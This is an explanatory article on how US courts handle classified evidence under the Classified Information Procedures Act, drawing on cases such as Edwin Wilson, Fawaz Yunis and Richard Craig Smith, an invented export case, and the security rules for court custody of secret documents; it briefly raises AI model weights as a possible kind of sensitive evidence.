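# Classified evidence in United States courts: the Classified Information Procedures Act, Guantanamo habeas cases and the question of AI safety disputes

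## Why secret evidence is a problem for courts

Courts in the United States ordinarily decide cases on evidence that both sides have seen and argued over in public. Classified information does not fit this practice because the executive branch has formally determined that disclosing it would damage national security. Congress wrote a procedure for handling it in criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 (CIPA), and federal judges wrote another for prisoners who challenge their detention at Guantanamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. Disputes about AI safety raise a related question, since the evidence may include a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or the results of tests for dangerous abilities, which a company or government may have good reason to keep out of the public record.

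The trial of Edwin Wilson shows the conflict clearly. Hughes (2003), in *United States v. Wilson*, reconstructed it from government files twenty years later. Wilson worked full-time for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1955 to early 1971, mostly undercover, and then for a secret Navy intelligence unit until 1976. In 1983 federal prosecutors in Houston tried him for exporting explosives to Libya, including a conspiracy to ship 20 tons of C-4 plastic explosive. His defense was that he had still been working for the CIA. While Wilson awaited trial, Taubman (1982) predicted in The New York Times, in *Wilson's Case Could Define The Power of Spies on Trial*, that classified information would play a pivotal part.

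The best evidence for Wilson's defense was in the CIA's files. He had no copies, because his secrecy oath forbade him to take or keep classified documents. He had his own word and three witnesses, and the trial judge did not let him present evidence about particular projects. To rebut the witnesses, prosecutors introduced an affidavit (a sworn written statement) from Charles Briggs, the CIA's third-ranking official. Briggs stated that, according to the agency's records, it had asked Wilson for services only once after he left the agency. The jurors deliberated for a day and asked the judge to read them the affidavit again. An hour later they convicted Wilson, who was sentenced to 17 years in prison.

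The affidavit was false. The CIA itself counted 80 non-social contacts with Wilson after he left the agency, and he had done some service for it on almost forty occasions. Lynn Hughes, the federal judge who reviewed the case, identified about two dozen government lawyers who had taken part in withholding the records, presenting the affidavit or declining to correct it. He set aside the Houston conviction, and Wilson left prison in 2004, according to the Houston Press.

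Officials suppressed documents and put false testimony before a jury, which no procedure permits, so the rules for handling secrets were not at fault. The ruling also did not affect Wilson's separate convictions in Virginia and New York. But the case shows why secret evidence is a problem, because the government prosecuting Wilson held the only papers that could corroborate him and decided alone that he would not see them. Hughes concluded that a government that chooses to prosecute "will have to yield its information about both the offense and defense". If a secret is too important to disclose, and nobody can find a way to present it in abstract form, the charges may have to be dropped. Much of the law on classified evidence is meant to soften this choice between disclosing secrets and dropping charges.

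### Who decides what is secret

Congress has passed some statutes on classification, but presidents have made most of the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The current order, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), gives the power to classify to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates. They can delegate this power to subordinates in writing.

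An official with the power to classify information may do so only when three conditions are met. First, the United States government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. Second, the information must belong to a listed category, such as military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. Third, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Under the first condition, a private company's trade secret does not become classified merely because it is dangerous.

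Information is classified as Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Officials who have significant doubt about which of two levels applies must choose the lower one, and if they have significant doubt about whether to classify information at all, they must leave it unclassified. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person or an agency.

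The executive branch enforces these limits on itself. A person who lawfully holds a document may challenge its classification within the agency and then appeal to a panel drawn from several departments. Courts have no authority to overrule a classification decision, according to *Keeping Government Secrets* (Reagan, 2013), a guide for judges from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. Under the executive order, a leak does not automatically declassify information, so a judge may have to protect a fact that newspapers have already printed.

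The Wilson review shows how secrecy can constrain a judge. The government argued that Wilson's contacts with the CIA were too trivial to have mattered to the jury, yet it also insisted, some 25 years after the events, that they stay hidden from the public. Judge Hughes replied that the work "cannot simultaneously be social-commercial trivia and a state secret". He clearly thought the secrecy was unjustified, but he had no power to declassify the file, even though he could throw out the conviction. His opinion therefore refers only to the part of the record that the government had agreed to make public.

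The executive order sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people ordinarily mean by a security clearance. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Finally, the person must have a need to know, meaning that he or she requires the particular information for an authorized task, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to every Top Secret file.

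Agencies further restrict access to the most sensitive material by dividing it into compartments. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources and methods, open only to people admitted to the specific compartment. According to Reagan, it is usually also marked Top Secret. A defense lawyer can pass a background investigation and still lack access to the compartment relevant to the client's case.

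Federal judges with life tenure need no clearance and may read whatever classified information they require to resolve the issues before them. Their law clerks do need clearances, as do magistrate judges, the junior judges who handle much of the preliminary work. In the Wilson review, the clerks had to obtain Top Secret clearances before they could sort the documents, and Wilson's lawyers had to read them in a vault. These precautions did not impress Hughes. Years into the review, the Justice Department admitted that commercial movers had come across two boxes of secret Wilson material in an unsecured room.

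### What a criminal defendant is owed

Such secrecy conflicts with several constitutional rights of people accused of crimes. The oldest complaint in Wilson's case concerned one of these, the right to disclosure of favorable evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must give the defense any evidence in their possession that tends to show innocence, even if they do not plan to use it. A convicted defendant who claims a breach must show that the evidence was favorable, that the government suppressed it, and that there is a reasonable probability the verdict would have been different had the jury known of it. The defendant does not have to show that a different verdict was more likely than not.

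Classification weakens this right in two ways. First, courts treat prosecutors as possessing whatever is in the files of agencies closely aligned with them, but it is less clear how this applies to intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) found no decision on whether the rule covers material that only those agencies hold, although in one leak prosecution a court counted the CIA as closely aligned because it had shared documents so freely with the prosecutor. Second, prosecutors may ask the judge to let them replace the original evidence with a substitution, which is a summary, a redacted version or an admission of fact, and the judge rules on the request without hearing from the defense. A conscientious judge can do this well, but still has to guess how a defense lawyer would have used the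 full document, and may not see that a harmless-looking line supports an alibi.

The Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses and evidence against them. When Ahmed Omar Abu Ali was tried on terrorism charges in a federal court in Virginia, the jurors saw complete classified documents, while he and his uncleared lawyer saw only redacted copies. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and nearby states, held that the government cannot "hide the evidence from the defendant, but give it to the jury". The government could instead declassify the documents, find an effective substitute or do without them. The court still upheld the conviction because it judged the error harmless.

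The same amendment guarantees the help of a lawyer, who needs to be able to talk with the client. A lawyer might read in a classified report that the client met a certain man on a certain day. The client may be the only person who can say whether the meeting took place and what it was about, yet a judge may forbid the lawyer to ask. Courts have held that the right to counsel allows some restrictions on what lawyer and client may discuss, but how much restriction it allows is one of the hardest questions in this area.

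The Sixth Amendment gives the accused a right to a public trial, and the public has its own claim to open proceedings under the First Amendment. That claim arose recently in the sentencing of John Bolton, national security adviser in the first Trump administration, who pleaded guilty in June 2026 to one count of retaining national defense information. Shortly before the hearing in December, the government asked the judge to hold parts of it in secret, and the extent of the request was also secret. *Trump Busted Trying to Punish Insider in Secret* (Palmer, 2026) reported that nine news organizations objected. They relied on a 1986 Fourth Circuit decision, which warned that judges compromise their own independence when they blindly accept the government's insistence on secrecy, with no notice to others and no statement of reasons.

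### Four audiences for one document

Judges usually have to decide which of four audiences may see a piece of secret evidence: the judge, the defense lawyer, the accused and the public. Each standard method of handling such evidence gives access to some of them and denies it to others.

A judge who hears or reads something *in camera* does so in private. *Ex parte* means that one side presents something to the judge without the other side seeing or hearing it. Lawyers often use the two terms together, but a hearing in camera may exclude only the public and still include the accused and the defense lawyer. When the government files a statement both in camera and ex parte, the judge reads it, but the public, the accused and the defense lawyer do not.

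A protective order is a court order that sets who may see sensitive material and how they must handle it. In a terrorism case, it commonly gives access to cleared counsel, a defense lawyer who holds a security clearance and may read classified material that the client may not. Keeping the accused from evidence that the lawyer has read strains the right to counsel. Sometimes even the judge does not see the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 suit over the crash of a bomber carrying secret equipment, the Supreme Court, without reading the accident report, upheld the government's refusal to produce it.

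Secret evidence is harder to handle in criminal trials because jurors must weigh it but are private citizens, not officials. Abu Ali's jurors were wrongly shown more of the evidence than he was. In 2013, the Fourth Circuit approved the opposite arrangement in the case of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of leaking to a journalist. Government witnesses were to testify from behind screens under false names. The court gave the real names to Sterling's side, since he might know some of the witnesses and need that knowledge for his defense, but withheld them from the jurors, to whom they would have meant nothing. The two cases suggest that it is usually safer, constitutionally, for the accused to know more than the jury than the reverse.

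Sterling's position also points to a difference between kinds of defendant that the Congressional Research Service regards as important. People accused of leaking or hoarding secrets generally know them already. Bolton had collected his in diary entries and sent them to relatives, and a hacker linked to Iran later got into his personal email account. The Associated Press article *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison for mishandling* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him on December 4, 2026 to six months in prison. Withholding the diaries from Bolton would achieve little, since he wrote them. In such a case the government worries that the public will learn the secrets, including through what the defendant might reveal in open court.

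In terrorism prosecutions, the accused has usually never seen the classified material, such as an intercepted call or an informant's report. The government wants to use this material, or at least hold the trial, without revealing it to the accused, the person it most fears will learn of it. The restrictions therefore fall on the person with the most at stake, who is often also best placed to spot an error.

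A defendant who already knows a secret may still need the document that proves it. Wilson knew what he had done for the CIA, so the government argued that he would have learned nothing new from its records. Hughes rejected the argument because Wilson lacked the papers to prove what he knew, and a jury would believe the agency's own files far more readily than it would believe him.

### Which rules govern which case

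The procedure depends on the type of case. In civil suits the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, a judge-made rule that lets it keep secret evidence out entirely, which sometimes ends the suit. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government used it to defeat a claim that it had infringed a patent and copyrights covering identification software. But if both sides already have access to the secret, Reagan notes, a court may be able to protect it from the public and continue the case with procedures similar to those of a criminal trial.

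The Guantanamo prisoners mostly challenge their detention through habeas corpus, a court proceeding in which a prisoner makes the jailer justify holding him. A judge decides, without a jury, whether the government has lawful grounds to hold the prisoner, who need not be charged with a crime. Congress did not write CIPA for such cases, and the federal judges in Washington who hear them have relied on their own protective orders.

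CIPA covers only criminal prosecutions. Congress passed it in October 1980, chiefly in response to graymail, a defendant's threat to reveal secrets at trial so that the government drops the case. Most courts agree that the Act created no new privilege to withhold evidence. It moved disputes over classified evidence to before trial, when a judge can settle them in private and the government can appeal before anything is disclosed.

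## The Classified Information Procedures Act, step by step

Before 1980, federal judges usually decided whether jurors could hear a piece of evidence, including classified evidence, when a lawyer offered it at trial. Widener (1985), writing for the Fourth Circuit in *United States of America, Appellant, v. Richard Craig Smith, Appellee*, explained that the government could not test a defendant's claim to need classified evidence until the trial began, and that it often dropped the charges rather than risk what the defense might reveal. In 1979, for example, the Justice Department dropped its perjury case against Robert Berrellez, an executive of the telephone company ITT accused of lying to a Senate committee about Chile.

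Congress began studying leaks about three years before it passed the Act. The study found that the more sensitive the leaked information was, the harder it was to try the leaker without repeating it in open court. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, a guide to the Act, the Senate Judiciary Committee did not regard graymail as only a trick. A lawyer who cross-examines a CIA witness in good faith may expose as much as one who is bluffing. Judges needed a way to tell a bluff from a real defense before any harm was done, and the government needed an early estimate of what secrets a trial would reveal. Graver's *The Classified Information Procedures Act* (2017) adopts an appeals court's idea that CIPA lets the government learn the "price" of a prosecution before going ahead.

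### From the charges to the protective order

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. Ruth Keller owns a small company that makes thermal cameras. Prosecutors charge her with selling two shipments to a buyer in a country under an American embargo. Keller admits the sales, but says she thought the CIA had approved them, because a man who called himself Paul told her the agency wanted to track the cameras. Jurors might believe her, since two years earlier she had supplied cameras to the CIA under a secret contract. The CIA also has a cable about the second shipment. Keller has never seen the cable, which reports that a clerk in the buyer's office heard her ask whether "Paul from the Agency" had cleared the sale.

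Prosecutors and the agency that owns the classified information start negotiating before the indictment. Section 9A, which Congress added in 2000, requires prosecutors to brief the agency as soon as they see that a prosecution could result. They cannot use its information without its permission, and Just Security describes the discussions as "often spirited". In leak cases, prosecutors want documents whose importance a jury will grasp at once, while the agency wants them to use the least sensitive documents available.

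Once prosecutors have charged Keller, either side can ask for a pretrial conference under section 2. The judge sets dates for the exchange of evidence, for Keller's notice of the secrets she plans to use and for the hearing on them. Prosecutors cannot use anything that she or her lawyer admits at the conference unless the admission is in writing and both have signed it. Prosecutors often use their request for the conference to explain the Act, because most judges have never handled a classified case.

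Section 1 defines classified information as anything the executive branch has classified, along with nuclear secrets protected by the Atomic Energy Act, so the judge must treat the cable as secret. If Keller were accused of leaking, section 10 would also require prosecutors to tell her which parts of the material they would rely on to prove that it concerned national defense.

The next step is the protective order, which the judge must issue if the government asks for one under section 3, although the two sides may argue over its terms. Keller's lawyer will generally need a security clearance and must follow security rules that the Chief Justice issues under section 9. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*, an archived set of instructions to prosecutors, suggests telling lawyers who resist a clearance that they will certainly delay their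 own access to classified information and may lose that access. Reality Winner's lawyers opposed the proposed order in her 2017 leak prosecution. The judge sided with the government, finding that the order did not stop the defense from using classified information and only required it to follow standard procedures.

### What the defense may see

In an ordinary case, prosecutors would give Keller the documents that the rules of discovery entitle her to. Under Section 4, the judge may instead let the government delete classified items (which can mean withholding a whole document), provide a summary, or provide a statement admitting the facts that the document would tend to prove. The U.S. Department of Justice instructs prosecutors to try first to keep as much classified material as possible out of discovery, and to propose summaries or admissions only for what remains.

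The usual test for what the government may withhold comes from the case of Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man accused of hijacking a Royal Jordanian airliner in Beirut in June 1985. The FBI recruited an acquaintance, Jamal Hamdan, who met Yunis many times while American agencies secretly intercepted their conversations. Hamdan lured Yunis to a yacht off Cyprus with talk of a drug deal, and FBI agents arrested him there. Yunis's lawyer asked for every recording. The trial judge called the conversations "just pure trivia", but ordered the government to hand over fourteen transcripts because they might bear on motive, credibility or entrapment.

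Sentelle (1989) reversed that order for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in *United States of America, Appellant, v. Fawaz Yunis*. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) that the government may keep a police informant's identity secret unless disclosure is "relevant and helpful to the defense of an accused". Sentelle applied the same standard to classified information. He and his colleagues read the transcripts and found at most three sentences or fragments that were even remotely relevant, and nothing that helped the defense. He also thought the trial judge had misjudged the danger of disclosure, because although the talk was trivial, the time and place of the interceptions would show a foreign intelligence service what American agencies could overhear.

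Reagan quotes the order in which a judge should take the questions from the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Hanna* (2011), the appeal of a man convicted of shipping telecommunications and navigation equipment to Iraq. The judge asks:

1. whether the material is discoverable, meaning that the ordinary rules would entitle the defense to it;
2. whether it is privileged, meaning that the government has a genuine claim to secrecy;
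3. whether it is "at least helpful to the defense".

The government has to establish the privilege and the defendant the rest, according to *United States v. Abraham Teklu Lemma*, an October 2025 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in an espionage case.

The "helpful" standard is easier to meet than the *Brady* rule, which covers only favorable evidence with a reasonable chance of changing the verdict. *USA v. Amawi, et al* (2012), a terrorism appeal in the Sixth Circuit, explains that helpful evidence includes everything *Brady* covers and much that it does not. The trial judge had used the two standards interchangeably. The appeals court reviewed the whole classified record itself, found nothing helpful in it and treated the mistake as harmless.

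### The judge as stand-in for the defense

Keller's cable shows why the last of those questions is hard. The cable is about the best evidence she could have if her defense is that she believed the CIA had approved the sale, but it would ruin a defense that she never dealt with the buyer. A judge cannot tell whether it helps her without knowing what her lawyer plans to argue, and section 4 allows the government to make its request in a written statement that the judge reads alone.

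Courts have also allowed hearings under section 4 that exclude the defense. In *Amawi* the prosecutors met the trial judge without the defense more than two dozen times, before and during the trial. The defendants objected that section 4 mentions only a written statement. The appeals court replied that every court to consider the question had allowed such hearings, and that a judge who can ask the government probing questions protects the defense better than one who can only read the government's filings. The defendants' lawyers had also applied for security clearances that the government never processed. The court said this did not change the result, because even a cleared lawyer has no right to see material until a judge has found it discoverable. But it warned that refusing to process clearances at all might rest on an improper assumption about how the trial judge would rule.

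The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Asgari* (2019) took the same view of a lawyer who already had a top-level clearance. He represented an Iranian scientist accused of stealing trade secrets. The trial judge had read the classified material and found nothing that would help the defense, but later ordered the government to show it to the lawyer because he was cleared. The appeals court reversed the order.

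Defense lawyers have long objected to these private meetings. In a brief supporting the defendant Modanlo, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) relied on a law review article whose title calls the ex parte relationship between judge and prosecutor "an unholy alliance". Even if everyone acts in good faith, prosecutors have instructions to withhold what they can, and the judge, the only person checking their work, does not know the defense's side of the case. The courts largely concede this. In *Amawi* the appeals judges said they were acting "as if we were in essence standby counsel for the defendants", and that they did not relish the position.

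Sentelle had called the defendant's difficulty a Catch-22 that was "more apparent than real". Yunis had taken part in every conversation on the tapes, so he could be expected to say roughly which parts would help him. That is a fair answer to Yunis, but a much weaker one for defendants who were not present at the events in the file, or who do not know that the government was watching. Keller, for example, remembers asking the buyer about Paul, but she does not know that a clerk overheard her or that the CIA has a written record of her question.

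A better remedy came from the prosecution of Lewis "Scooter" Libby, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, for obstructing justice. In 2006 the judge let the government submit classified documents to him privately, but only with a sworn explanation of why they were classified, what harm disclosure would do, and why Libby's cleared lawyers had no need to know their contents. He also let those lawyers explain what they needed for the defense in a private filing that prosecutors could not read.

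This has since become common. In the 2025 *Lemma* ruling, Judge John Bates refused to let the defense argue against a section 4 request with knowledge of its contents, since that would defeat the purpose of the request. But he invited the defense to describe its theory to him ex parte, and the government did not object. In Keller's case, such a filing might explain that the second shipment left on March 9 and that her defense depends on what she believed that day. The judge would then see why it matters that the clerk heard her question on March 3. Keller's lawyer still has to describe the defense without knowing which fact in the file matters, and cannot correct the judge's reading of a document afterwards. In this example, the judge sees the point and orders the government to give the lawyer the cable.

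Judges sometimes go further and compensate the defense for what it cannot see. Muhammad Salah, whom prosecutors in Chicago accused of helping to fund Hamas, argued that Israeli secret police had tortured him into confessing. In *United States v. Marzook*, the 2006 ruling on his confession, the judge heard most of the evidence with both sides present, but heard a small part, about the credibility of the Israeli witnesses, without Salah or his lawyers. Because they could not answer that part, she drew "adverse inferences" against the government. As Reagan describes it, she in effect put a thumb on the scale for the defendant, taking nothing from the secret evidence in the government's favor. She still allowed the jury to hear the confession. This method suits a judge who is deciding the facts herself, but it would be harder to use with jurors, who may not know the secret evidence exists and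 so cannot easily discount it.

### The defendant's notice and the closed hearing

Section 5 requires Keller to notify the court and prosecutors in writing of any classified information she reasonably expects to disclose. She must do so by the judge's deadline or, if there is none, within thirty days before trial. Her notice lists the cable and the secret contract. It need contain only "a brief description", but courts expect it to be specific. "My past work for the CIA" would be too vague, so she should name the contract, its date and what she supplied. She does not have to explain why the information is relevant. If she leaves something out, the judge may bar her from using it and from questioning witnesses about it.

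Defendants have argued that this forces them to reveal their defense before trial, violating their rights to remain silent and to confront witnesses. The judge in the case of Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist at Los Alamos, rejected that argument. The judge reasoned that Lee was no worse off than a defendant who must give advance notice of an alibi or insanity defense, and that the Constitution does not guarantee the right to "undiminished surprise" in cross-examination. That is probably right, but the comparison is limited because a defendant with an alibi usually has to reveal much less of the defense.

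Admiral John Poindexter was prosecuted in the Iran–Contra affair, which involved secret arms sales to Iran and aid to rebels in Nicaragua. The government gave his lawyers hundreds of thousands of pages, many without proper classification markings. The lawyers needed to know which of the papers they wanted to use were classified, but asking would have shown prosecutors what the defense was planning. The two sides agreed that government security officers would review the papers the defense picked without telling prosecutors which ones they were.

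After Keller files her notice, the government may ask for a hearing under section 6(a) on the "use, relevance, or admissibility" of the classified information she listed. The judge must close the hearing to the public if the Attorney General certifies that an open one might reveal that information. The defense usually attends, unlike at the private meetings under section 4. The judge must rule on each item in writing, and must rule before trial if the government requested the hearing before trial. If the judge lets Keller use the information, section 6(f) generally requires prosecutors to show her the evidence they expect to use to rebut it.

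The ordinary rules of evidence apply, and they can be enough to exclude classified evidence. But a ruling on relevance is only as reliable as the government's account of its own files. In 1984 the Fifth Circuit upheld the Houston judge's ruling that the classified evidence Edwin Wilson wanted to use was irrelevant. Nearly two decades later, Judge Hughes established that the CIA's affidavit was false.

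Judges disagree about whether they may exclude relevant evidence because it is secret. Richard Craig Smith, a former Army intelligence employee, was accused of selling the Soviets details of five double-agent operations for $11,000. He said that two men calling themselves Ken White and Danny Ishida had persuaded him that he was doing it for the CIA. The trial judge ruled that some of the classified evidence Smith offered was relevant and therefore admissible. A three-judge appeals panel agreed in *United States v. Smith*. Because the Act's definition of classified information leaves the judgment about national security to the executive branch, the panel reasoned, the trial judge had good practical reason not to weigh the harm from disclosure himself.

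The full Fourth Circuit then threw out both decisions by seven votes to five (Kapsidelis, 1985, *Secrets Barred As Evidence In Va. Spy Trial*). Widener wrote that Congress had said the Act would not change the law of evidence, which had always included privileges. The trial judge should therefore weigh the public interest in secrecy against the defendant's need for the evidence, as *Roviaro* required for informants. Widener thought it would be odd to protect a police informant at home better than a CIA source abroad. He also thought it did not matter that Smith already knew the secrets, because the danger lay in the public learning them. The Fourth Circuit sent the case back for a new ruling, and a jury acquitted Smith in 1986.

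The Eleventh Circuit reads the same statute the other way. In *United States v. Baptista-Rodriguez*, Kravitch (1994) held that a judge "may not take into account the fact that evidence is classified" in deciding whether it is admissible. If the evidence is admissible, the government has to offer a substitute. The Second Circuit had also applied the ordinary rules of evidence when Wilson appealed his New York conviction. In 1990, a judge in Florida took this view and let an accused hijacker use classified evidence to argue that the hijacking had been a CIA operation.

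Kravitch's reading fits the design of the Act better. Congress provided for secrecy after the ruling on admissibility, first through substitutes and then through the Attorney General's right to object. If the judge also weighs secrecy at the hearing, the government can win without offering a substitute or facing any consequence for its objection. Smith made much the same argument, and Widener rejected it, reasoning that it would take away a privilege the government had before 1980. The D.C. Circuit has never decided whether judges may weigh secrecy in this way when the evidence helps the defense. Bates noted in 2025 that the question was still open.

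### A fair substitute and an unfair one

Suppose the judge rules that Keller may use the cable. Her lawyer has read it, but the clerk could be in danger if it came out in court. Under section 6(c), the government may offer a statement admitting the relevant facts or a summary of the cable instead. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the cable itself would.

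| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original cable | SECRET. On March 3 LANTERN, a clerk in the buyer's shipping office, heard Keller ask the buyer whether "Paul from the Agency" had cleared the second shipment. The buyer said yes. Headquarters has no record of an officer using that name with Keller. |
| Fair summary | In early March, before the second shipment left, a person heard Keller ask the buyer whether "Paul from the Agency" had cleared it. The buyer said yes. The CIA has no record of an officer using that name with Keller. |
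| Unfair summary | In March Keller discussed the second shipment with the buyer. The CIA has no record that it approved the sale. |

The fair version hides the code name, the clerk's job and the exact date. It keeps the facts Keller needs for her defense, that she asked and was told yes before she shipped the cameras, and it also keeps the sentence that hurts her. The unfair version leaves out her question, which her defense depends on, and turns a narrow statement about one name into a broad denial. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) reports that courts do not require precise equivalence between a summary and the classified original, but that the summary must be "evenhanded, worded in a neutral fashion" and not tilted toward the government.

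Even with the fair summary, Keller cannot call the clerk as a witness, and jurors may give less weight to an unnamed person. The judge must use judgment to decide whether she keeps "substantially" the same ability to defend herself, and judges do sometimes reject the government's requests. Courts have also had to decide what can replace testimony from a witness the defense cannot reach.

At Salah's trial, the government admitted that Israeli officers had authority to use hoods, handcuffs and shackles in interrogations, so nobody had to introduce the classified proof. The judge told the jurors that they would hear such admissions in place of classified information and should decide what weight to give them. Salah's lawyers were able to question the officers about how they had treated him. In 2007 the jury acquitted Salah of the main charge, racketeering conspiracy, but convicted him of obstruction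 of justice.

Prosecutors have used substitution beyond its original purpose. In Jeffrey Sterling's leak case, they wanted substitutes for their own exhibits. The defense replied that "the government cannot graymail itself" and that if prosecutors wanted a secret in evidence, they could declassify it or do without it. The judge still allowed limited substitutions. In 2011, in the case of Thomas Drake, a former employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), another judge let prosecutors substitute for unclassified material because a separate statute protects information about the agency's activities. The Congressional Research Service concludes from these rulings that CIPA adds to judges' existing powers and does not replace them.

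Section 8 of the Act covers classified evidence during the trial. A document can be shown to the jury without being declassified. The judge may admit only part of it, unless fairness requires the whole. If Keller's lawyer asks a witness a question that might reveal classified information the judge hasn't ruled on, the government can object, and the judge can have each side privately outline the answer it expects.

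### The Attorney General's objection and the early appeal

If the judge rejects every substitute for the cable, the government can appeal before the case ends, which ordinary litigants mostly cannot do. Section 7 allows such appeals from orders to disclose classified information, penalties for refusing to disclose it, and refusals to issue a protective order. Before trial, the government has fourteen days to appeal, and the trial cannot start until the appeals court has ruled. If the government appeals during trial, the judge must adjourn. The appeals court must then hear argument within four days of the adjournment and decide within four days of the argument, not counting weekends and holidays. If necessary, it can do so without written briefs or a written opinion.

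Only the government can bring this appeal. Keller would have to wait until after a conviction to challenge a ruling against her. The government won the early appeals in the cases of Yunis, Smith and Asgari, but it lost in *U.S. v. Clegg* in 1984, when the Ninth Circuit upheld an order to disclose classified documents to a man accused of illegally exporting firearms.

As a last resort, the government can use section 6(e), under which the Attorney General or one of a few senior deputies files an affidavit objecting to disclosure. The judge must then forbid the defendant to reveal the information, and cannot review whether the objection is wise. The judge must also dismiss the charges, unless dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. In that case the judge imposes a lesser penalty, such as dismissing some of the counts, deciding the disputed issue against the government or striking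 a witness's testimony. In Keller's case, the judge might treat it as established that she believed the CIA approved the sale. The government can appeal before any of these penalties takes effect, and can still withdraw its objection.

Joseph Fernandez, who had been the CIA's station chief, or senior officer, in Costa Rica, was charged with lying to investigators about his part in supplying the Nicaraguan rebels. His defense needed classified facts about CIA stations and the agency's projects in Costa Rica. Judge Claude Hilton ruled that he could use them and found the government's substitutes inadequate. In November 1989 Attorney General Dick Thornburgh filed an objection to disclosing the information, and Hilton dismissed the whole case. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 1990.

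Lawrence Walsh, who was prosecuting Fernandez, did not want this outcome and complained that much of the information was already public. He was an independent counsel, appointed to investigate the administration from outside the Justice Department. In an ordinary case, the department that wants the conviction also decides whether keeping the secret matters more than the conviction. Here the Attorney General could end Walsh's prosecution of a government officer, and no judge could review his reasons. Later courts have cited the Fernandez appeal for the rule that they have no authority to question such judgments. The Act protected Fernandez from a trial without his evidence, but it could not protect the public's interest in having the trial.

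Oliver North, the White House aide at the center of the same affair, did go to trial, but only after Walsh dropped the two broadest counts, conspiracy and theft, in January 1989. The administration would not release the classified information those counts required. After the trial, Judge Gerhard Gesell wrote that the Act was "ill-suited to a case of this type" and needed amendment. He admitted that he had not always followed it strictly, and noted that the executive branch had allowed the trial to continue by waiving many of its objections. Under CIPA, the court rules on each item of classified information separately and may allow a substitute for it. When the whole case concerns secret government policy, there may be more items than a court can get through, and the trial then depends on the government's willingness to disclose them.

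Many conflicts over secrets never reach a judge. Section 12 requires the Justice Department to have guidelines for deciding whether to prosecute when a case might reveal classified information, and to record its reasons in writing when it declines. Under section 13, the Attorney General reports those cases to committees of Congress twice a year, orally or in writing. The Act may have reduced graymail in court, but graymail may still keep prosecutors from bringing some charges, and outsiders have no good way to count those cases.

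### Proposals to amend the Act

Congress has made only minor changes to CIPA, such as adding the briefing requirement in section 9A and changing how days are counted for appeals. Much of the argument over the act concerns section 4, which does not state what kind of privilege the government is using when it withholds evidence. The Second and Ninth Circuits treat it as the state secrets privilege and require the head of the responsible department to claim it formally. The Fourth and Fifth do not, and Bates sided with them in 2025. A House committee wrote in 1980 that the state secrets privilege does not apply in criminal cases, but the Second Circuit found that statement too broad.

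*Discovering the Artichoke* (2014) describes CIPA as misunderstood and suggests that the classified information privilege and the state secrets privilege may both derive from the Constitution and the common law. Whatever their origins, there is good reason to keep them separate in criminal cases. The state secrets privilege is absolute in civil suits, where the government is often the defendant. In a criminal case the government has chosen to prosecute, and an absolute privilege would let it convict people while withholding evidence that might clear them.

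In November 2024, the Congressional Research Service described two earlier bills that had not become law. One would have required the Attorney General to sign a declaration claiming the privilege whenever the government wanted to limit a defendant's access to classified information. That would settle the disagreement among the circuits and make a senior official responsible for each request, but it would cause some delay. The other would have barred prosecutors from showing a jury classified evidence that the defendant had not received, which would add the Fourth Circuit's ruling for Abu Ali to the statute. As the Service describes them, neither bill would let a cleared defense lawyer take part in the section 4 hearing, which is what the lawyers in *Amawi* wanted.

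## Security officers, clearances and secure rooms

When the judge lets Ruth Keller's lawyer read the CIA's cable, somebody has to carry it to the courthouse, lock it up and keep a record of where it goes. Section 9 of CIPA requires the Chief Justice to write security rules for handling such material, after consulting the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense. Chief Justice Warren Burger issued the first set in February 1981. Chief Justice John Roberts replaced it with a version that took effect on January 15, 2011. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law, still carries that version in its notes to the U.S. Code.

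The rules apply to any federal criminal case in which a court holds classified information or expects to receive it. The judge must appoint a court security officer, a Justice Department specialist who helps the court protect the material. The formal title is Classified Information Security Officer, because courthouse guards are also called court security officers. The officer is responsible to the judge for every classified item in the court's custody, including briefs, notes and transcripts.

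### The cable's route through the court

The judge sees the cable first, when deciding under section 4 whether the defense may have it. *National Security Case Management* (Reagan 2011), a guide based on case files and interviews with judges, describes one such review in the terrorism trial of Jose Padilla in Florida. An agent from the intelligence agency that controlled the evidence brought the original to the security officer, who took it to the judge in her chambers. The agent and the officer waited outside her door while she read. Security officers advise judges to take precautions such as closing doors and covering windows, but need not watch them read.

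Whoever receives a classified document signs a receipt, which goes back to the security officer. The officer logs everything that enters or leaves the court's custody and must give the judge an inventory on request.

Keller's cable is marked Secret, so the court can keep it in an approved safe in a secure room, often in the judge's chambers. The rules require a separate container for each case and allow only the security officer, the officer's alternates and cleared court staff to have the combination. A judge in Seattle left the combination entirely to the officer because he preferred not to deal with the lock.

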